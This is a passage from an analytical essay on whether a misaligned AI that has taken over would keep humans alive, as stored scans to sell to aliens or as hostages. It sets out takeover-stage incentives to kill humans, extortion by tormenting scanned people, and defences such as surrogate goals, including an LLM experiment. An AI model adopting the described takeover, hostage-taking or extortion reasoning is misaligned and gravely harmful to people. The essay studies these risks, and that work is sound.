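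Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, also finds that patience protects humans, but for a different reason. In his model, a misaligned AI that nobody can resist wants what humans produce. If it is patient enough, it takes only part of their output each year, because taking too much would leave it less to take later. That AI needs to look only a few years ahead, while an AI hoping for alien buyers may wait hundreds of millions of years for any income.

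Even an AI that doesn't mind waiting should discount a future payment for the chance that it never receives it. Someone might destroy the AI, or its goals might change so much that the payment would not serve the ones it has now. Ord thinks a civilization spread over many galaxies would survive most disasters, but he regards drifting values as a serious risk over such long periods. A one in 100 million chance each year of losing everything has the same effect as an annual discount rate of 10⁻⁸.

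### Competing AIs

If AIs compete on Earth, one of them could lose a lot from even a short delay. Suppose two AIs control equal industries that double every month. If one stops growing for a month to shelter people while the other carries on, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half, losing a third of what it would have had. That is about 20 billion times the loss from the same delay in an empty universe without a rival. The two could avoid this by agreeing to pause together or to share the work. Greenblatt therefore expects competition to doom humans only if the AIs can't coordinate and keeping people alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources.

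In Thompson's model, competition between AIs helps humans because humans can leave a greedy AI for a milder one and take their future output with them. This doesn't help stored scans, because they can't leave and an AI that keeps them for sale doesn't need humans to produce anything.

Competition would also lower the price. If two AIs from Earth both had scans of everyone, an alien buyer could get them to undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of making a copy. An AI that expected this might not bother to scan anyone, or might try to destroy its rival's scans.

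The gain from keeping humans can also be too small to act on. Greenblatt notes that human organizations almost never carry out tiny tasks that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, partly because somebody has to organize them. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at getting such tasks done, but allows that it could have a slight reason to keep humans and never get around to it.

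### Keeping options open, and the danger of doing so

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that an uncertain AI should avoid killing humans because it couldn't undo the killing. The value of keeping the choice open depends on what the AI could learn before it had to choose again. It wouldn't learn much about neighbouring civilizations in the first few centuries, but it could learn how to scan brains properly and might change its mind about how alien civilizations bargain.

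The case for killing people also gets weaker with time. In a forum discussion of the idea, one participant argued that killing humans could be very useful to an AI during a takeover, and again while it needed the Earth's atoms for its first large construction projects. Once it had the resources of other stars, those atoms would hardly matter. An AI that spared people through these early stages might have little reason to kill anyone afterward.

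But living humans could be dangerous in the meantime. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* warns that they might build a second AI or side with a rival civilization at first contact. A one in 100 million chance that they make the AI lose everything is an expected loss of 10⁻⁸, four times the favourable gain. An AI that had only recently seized power would struggle to be confident that the risk was that low. Scans that aren't run can't rebel, so they are much safer to keep.

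Keeping either living people or scans might provoke an attack. A neighbour that cares enough about humans to trade for them may care enough to take them by force, especially if it is stronger than the AI. If the AI would lose 1 percent of its territory in a war, a one in 4 million chance that keeping humans starts such a war would cancel the whole favourable gain. The AI could reduce this risk by hiding the scans, which are tiny, and offering them only to neighbours it considered safe, but it would then find fewer buyers.

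Having no humans could also endanger the AI if it met an alien AI that punished others for destroying their makers. The forum participant who described the stages gave a 10 percent chance of meeting aliens and a 10 percent chance that having preserved humans would then make a difference. Together, these give a 1 percent risk to the AI's survival that preserving humans would avoid. If that were right, avoiding punishment would be worth ten million times as much as the billionth needed to shelter people, and the AI wouldn't need to consider payment.

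But the participant gave no argument for the 0.1, and small chances of disaster also weigh against keeping humans. Greenblatt's critic in the comments compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies believing in God. A version with several gods has to account for the possibility that they want different things. Similarly, some powerful aliens might punish an AI for killing its makers, and others for holding them captive. An AI that kept people and treated them well would be in less danger from either than one that kept them as hostages.

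### What people have guessed

The published probabilities range from around 1 percent to 85 percent, but they measure different things. All of them assume that a misaligned AI has taken over.

| Source | Guess | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, original notes | 85% | The AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whatever the source |
| Greenblatt, original notes | About 70% | It has a small motive, and that motive is enough |
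| Greenblatt, later comment | 35% | The AI itself cares enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive |
| Greenblatt, later comment | 75% | Trade would make spending that much worthwhile, under two conditions |
| His critic | Under 1%, before allowing for model uncertainty | Trade saves people from death or something like it |
| Reader on Redwood Research's blog | 5–10% | The AI keeps humans because of aliens, whether it meets them or only predicts them |
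| Forum participant | 1% | The risk to the AI's survival from aliens that preserving humans would remove |

Greenblatt's 75 percent is conditional on the AI caring about acausal trade and on nobody offering it more for some other outcome. In an empty universe, an AI willing to give up a ten-billionth of its potential resources could accept about half a year's delay. He estimates that this is enough to shelter people, but it might not be enough to leave the Earth intact. Asked how much of his original estimate depended on trade, he answered "maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic".

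None of his figures separates payment by aliens the AI would meet from acausal trade and simulation arguments, so such payment could account for most of the 75 percent or hardly any of it. The 75 percent therefore can't replace the first three factors in the test.

Greenblatt and his critic also differ partly because they disagree about whether people kept as scans have survived. The critic also accused Greenblatt of confusing the expected value of a chance that an AI cares with the probability that it does. Keeping people alive would take so few resources that even a small chance has a high expected value, but this doesn't make it more likely that the AI cares.

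On the favourable guesses, storing everyone is a sensible bet for an AI that cares about small expected gains. But the humans need the sale to happen, and there is only a 1 in 400 chance that anyone ever buys them.

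## What would happen to humans kept for this purpose?

Most humans kept for trade would probably experience nothing for hundreds of millions of years, because an AI can store scans of people without running them. What happened to them later would depend on whether the AI sold them or used them for threats. If it sold them, it would want them in whatever condition the buyer preferred. If it used them for threats, it would need its alien neighbour to believe that it would hurt the humans.

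| Stage | Gain from treating them well | Gain from hurting them | Gain from not running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wait | Evidence of restraint, and a longer human history to sell | None as leverage | Fewer resources used, and no revolt |
| The negotiation | Healthy people for a buyer to question | A more believable threat | Untouched originals to offer |
| A refusal | A better offer for the next neighbour | A name for keeping its word | Goods that stay intact |
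| A completed deal | Repeat custom | A second ransom, using copies | Copies to sell elsewhere |

### The long wait

Until the AI meets an alien civilization, it has nobody to threaten. Running the scanned people in good conditions might be worthwhile if buyers later want a continuous human history. Storing the scans without running them uses fewer resources and suits buyers who want the people as they were when scanned. Someone scanned at the takeover and not run again until after a sale would feel as if no time had passed, even after a billion years.

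Any people the AI kept physically alive would live under guard, but the AI wouldn't have to keep them poor or primitive to stay safe. In the comments under Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, a critic argued that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with feeding that person.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes a way to give an AI more reason to treat humans well. Humanity would send aliens a message asking them to favour an AI that had treated its creators well, and promising to apply the same rule to any AI they create. If the aliens start a billion light-years away and both they and the AI spread at half the speed of light, a message sent when the AI sets out would reach the aliens' frontier about 330 million years before the AI does. The message might be far too faint to read by then, but its text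 could end up in the AI's training data and lead the AI to take the prospect of being judged by aliens more seriously.

Suffering during the wait would more likely come from research than from cruelty. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor argue that an AI without compassion would accept suffering for even the slightest benefit to its goals, for instance in simulations of past Earths. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, adds that a civilization might simulate how other intelligent species evolve to avoid harmful encounters with them, and leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate. An AI that wanted to learn how aliens bargain would have the same reason to run such simulations. It could also experiment on copies of its human scans, delete the copies, and still sell the original scans as untouched.

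### The negotiation

Once the AI meets an alien civilization it wants to sell humans to, it benefits from letting the buyer wake a few people and find them healthy and sane. An AI that wants to extort the aliens may instead hurt a few people in advance to make its threat credible.

Even an extortionist would probably leave most of its hostages alone at this stage. The neighbour can't undo past suffering by giving in, so any harm beyond a demonstration wastes resources. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a demonstration doesn't work if the threatener can act only long after the dispute is over. The AI would therefore need its victims at the border, because an order to hurt people on Earth would take half a billion years to arrive.

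A seller can also have a reason to be cruel. Suppose a neighbour would pay up to 100 units to restore a billion people from storage. If the AI first runs those people in misery, and the neighbour counts their continued misery as a loss of 50, rescuing them is worth 150 to the neighbour. The AI can therefore raise the price by making people suffer before the neighbour arrives, and the deal still looks like a sale. The neighbour can remove this incentive by never paying more for people in misery than for people in storage. That would apply its refusal policy to the extra 50 units, and it would have to accept losing some people it could have saved.

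If other civilizations had bought copies of the scans, the neighbour could face several extortionists at once. Baumann calls this a threat auction, in which each extortionist tries to outdo the rest with a larger threat. The victim can't give in to them all, so some are more likely to carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions work badly for extortionists, because every new demand makes refusing everyone more attractive. But the humans would suffer even if only one extortionist wrongly expected its threat to work.

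### After a refusal

If an AI tries to sell its scans of humans to an alien civilization and fails, it returns them to storage until it meets another civilization, or deletes them if it expects no more buyers. An AI that threatens to harm humans would usually rather back down if the threat fails, but it will carry out the threat if it can't back down or wants others to notice.

The AI's commitment to its threat could go wrong. Suppose the AI keeps its hostages 1,000 light-years behind the border, where the neighbour can't easily raid them, and a machine there will start tormenting them on a fixed date unless news of a payment arrives. If the neighbour takes longer than expected to decide, the news could arrive too late even though the neighbour paid in full.

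The AI could also misjudge whether a neighbour will give in, or accept that many will refuse. In the earlier example, the AI still gains overall from making threats even if it ends up hurting people in nearly ten cases out of 11, or in about 999 out of 1,000 if the torment uses very little computing.

Finally, the AI might want to frighten alien civilizations it meets later by hurting people. It could fake the suffering if they couldn't inspect its computers, but if they could, it would have a reason to make the suffering real.

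*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes a way to avoid harm, called renegotiation. Each side hands its decision to a program, and if the two default choices would produce a wasteful result, the programs switch to a result that is at least as good for both. If the AI torments the humans after a refusal, it loses 1 unit and the neighbour loses 100, so both would normally prefer that it didn't. An AI that wanted to use the torment as an advertisement would ask for something in return for giving it up.

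### How likely is this, and how bad could it get?

Greenblatt thinks threats would probably leave humans worse off than dead. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he calls active motives to kill humans "pretty unlikely, but not impossible" and estimates that they add an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction. Those figures cover every such motive, including strange preferences left over from training, and he gives no separate number for threats. The 4 percent also covers only extinctions within 300 years of the takeover, so it excludes anything an AI might do at a distant border hundreds of millions of years later.

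Althaus and Gloor discuss threats as one of several routes to s-risks, or suffering risks, which are events that would cause a significant amount of suffering compared with all the suffering we should expect in the future. They say only that if one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other isn't, the uncompassionate side could extort the other by threatening to cause terrible suffering. They argue that each route may be improbable, but the chance that at least one of them happens could be fairly high. That argument is a reason to worry about future suffering in general, but it adds little to the case that an AI would threaten aliens with harm to humans.

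DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. There is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. But he thinks AIs in conflict might create suffering as a tactic even if none of them wanted it and all of them ended up worse off.

The number of victims would depend mostly on how many minds the AI created. If running a mind takes 20 watts, as a human brain does, a star like the sun emits enough power to run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds. That is more than two quadrillion for each of the eight billion people the AI could have scanned. Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk involves a similar number, 10²⁵ unhappy beings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to possibly trillions of suffering beings, which is far fewer. A trillion minds at 20 watts each would use only about as much power as human civilization does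 today.

Tormenting everyone alive at the takeover would be worse than any atrocity in history. But in the largest cases, nearly all the suffering would fall on copies and newly made minds, so an AI that had kept no humans could cause almost as much suffering. People who want to reduce total suffering therefore have more reason to worry about whether AIs make threats than about whether a misaligned AI keeps humans.

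The AI might threaten fewer minds than it could run. Suppose a neighbouring civilization counts the torment of a billion people as a loss of 100 units. If it is certain the AI would carry out its threat, the AI can extract 10 units by threatening slightly more than 100 million people. If it sees only a 10 percent chance of that, the AI has to threaten more than a billion. Doubts about a threat can therefore make it larger, and more minds suffer if the AI does carry it out.

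### Giving threats a harmless target

A neighbour could protect potential victims by adopting a surrogate goal, which gives extortionists something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently came up with something similar.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears death threats. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob, who wants her money, can now threaten to make the sphere. If she refuses to pay and he makes it, she is still alive.

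An alien neighbour could do the same by coming to care as much about the sphere as about a billion tormented humans. If making the sphere also uses 1 unit of the AI's resources, the bargain is unchanged for the AI. The table gives the neighbour's losses according to its original values.

| What happens | The AI threatens humans | The AI threatens to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour pays | AI +10, neighbour −10 | AI +10, neighbour −10 |
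| The neighbour refuses and the AI goes ahead | AI −1, neighbour −100 | AI −1, neighbour 0 |

The neighbour may still lose resources, because it has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one. The benefit comes when bargaining fails, and it extends to minds the AI would have created as hostages, since the AI no longer needs any victims.

For this to work, the AI must believe that the neighbour really cares about spheres. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains why it is hard to convince an extortionist of this. People usually judge what others value by watching what they do. A civilization that has spent 100 million years rescuing weak creatures plainly cares about them. If it has never done anything about spheres, an extortionist will doubt that it cares about spheres and will threaten the creatures instead. The civilization could hunt for spheres to prove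 its concern, but that would waste resources. Baumann hopes that advanced AIs could make their goals visible to everyone, which would avoid the problem.

The AI also has to find threatening the surrogate about as attractive as threatening humans, and only the AI may know how many resources each threat would take to carry out. Suppose the neighbour thinks tormenting people would take 1 unit of resources and chooses a surrogate to match, but the AI can do it with a tenth of a unit. The AI then still prefers to threaten humans. The neighbour could instead choose a surrogate that takes only a twentieth of a unit, but extortion would then be profitable if one neighbour in 200 gave in, instead of about one in 100. The neighbour would attract more threats, though they would be more likely to be harmless.

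Baumann worries that extortionists might punish anyone who adopted a surrogate goal that made threats less profitable, and that they would target what the victim originally cared about.

The AI could also strengthen its threat by threatening humans and spheres together. Baumann suggests making the loss grow with the size of the sphere, so that an extortionist who wants a stronger threat makes a bigger sphere instead of threatening the original target.

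Yudkowsky objected that a mind wouldn't keep a surrogate goal, because once it truly cares about spheres, it has a reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replied that the mind could commit itself to keeping its new values. He also thinks the problem may not arise for an agent that chooses a policy in advance and sticks to it, because it can respond to sphere threats as planned without changing its values.

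Coordination is a more serious obstacle here. If several civilizations care about humans but each chooses a different surrogate, the AI can put pressure on all of them by threatening humans, but on only one by threatening to make a particular surrogate object. It may then go back to threatening humans. To prevent this, the civilizations would need matching surrogates, but neighbours on opposite sides of the AI's territory might be unable to exchange messages for a billion years or more.

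In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues report what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, for example by offering to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the user leaves a market. In the surrogate version, the threatener would burn the $100 instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

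Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on suitable responses worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and answers the translation in a fresh context. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to check that the models didn't become too concerned with saving banknotes. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed behaviour by 1 to 5 percent, and training changed it by about 9 percent.

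Oesterheld and colleagues used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and tested only the victim's side, not whether a real extortionist would switch targets. They also note that it's hard to match responses when the victim can do more than give in or refuse. For example, a neighbour might try to rescue tormented humans by force, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a sphere would be.

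Baumann also considers a surrogate that would be good by the victim's original values. For example, a neighbour that wanted humans restored could make itself dread their restoration. If an AI then threatened to restore them and carried out the threat, it would give a billion people good lives. He calls this version particularly brittle.

### Life after a deal

An alien civilization that pays a ransom may stop the threat only temporarily, because the humans stay in the AI's computers unless the deal includes handing them over. If the AI sells them, their lives depend on the buyer. Once paid, the AI has no further reason to care what happens to them, except perhaps to keep the buyer willing to trade again.

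A buyer that was kind to existing beings might give people bodies, or a simulated world if they preferred one, and let them run their own affairs. They would still be a tiny minority inside an alien civilization, and the Earth they remembered might no longer exist. A curious buyer might prefer to keep them in a managed reserve. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he wasn't confidently ruling out a small human future in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer, or even around a star. One commenter thought a zoo was much the same as an AI taking the rest of the universe and leaving humans alone.

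The buyer might also alter people. Soares pointed out that humans who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals suffering or to make it prettier. A buyer that preserved humanity in the same way would end up with an improved copy, which Soares doesn't count as survival.

A buyer could treat humans terribly by mistake. For example, a civilization run by an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might offer a lot for humans and then make them miserable. DiGiovanni warns that an AI whose makers almost succeeded in giving it good values may be more dangerous than an indifferent one, because its goals would involve suffering and it could end up increasing suffering instead of reducing it. In a similar reversal, a bug at OpenAI once led a language model to maximize the outputs that people rated poorly.

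### Does uploading without consent count as survival?

Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as death if they wouldn't accept it on reflection, even if they object only because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. On his definition, the same scan could count as survival if a buyer restored the person and treated them kindly, but as death if the buyer kept them in a zoo. He also counts changing someone without informed consent as death if they would consider it as bad as dying, or if it makes them an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. People altered this much by a buyer would also have died in his sense, even if they seemed happy.

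This test is hard to apply to scans, because whoever runs a scan can edit it. A restored person's approval counts only if nobody has changed what they approve of. Asking people before scanning them helps a little, but someone whose only alternative is death isn't choosing freely.

A critic told Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the universe, so confident predictions of death would mislead them if wrong. Soares answered that he regards restoration by aliens as a kind of afterlife. People who believe in heaven still warn each other about lethal dangers without mentioning it, and he thought he could likewise say humanity will die without discussing what aliens might do with the scans. He also guessed that people would realize on reflection that they cared about more than themselves and those close to them.

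People disagree about whether being uploaded is death, and some buyers would want to know what each person thought. A person who regarded it as death might not want a buyer to run the scan at all. The AI could ask everyone before scanning them and store the answers with the files, but it could just as easily make the answers up.
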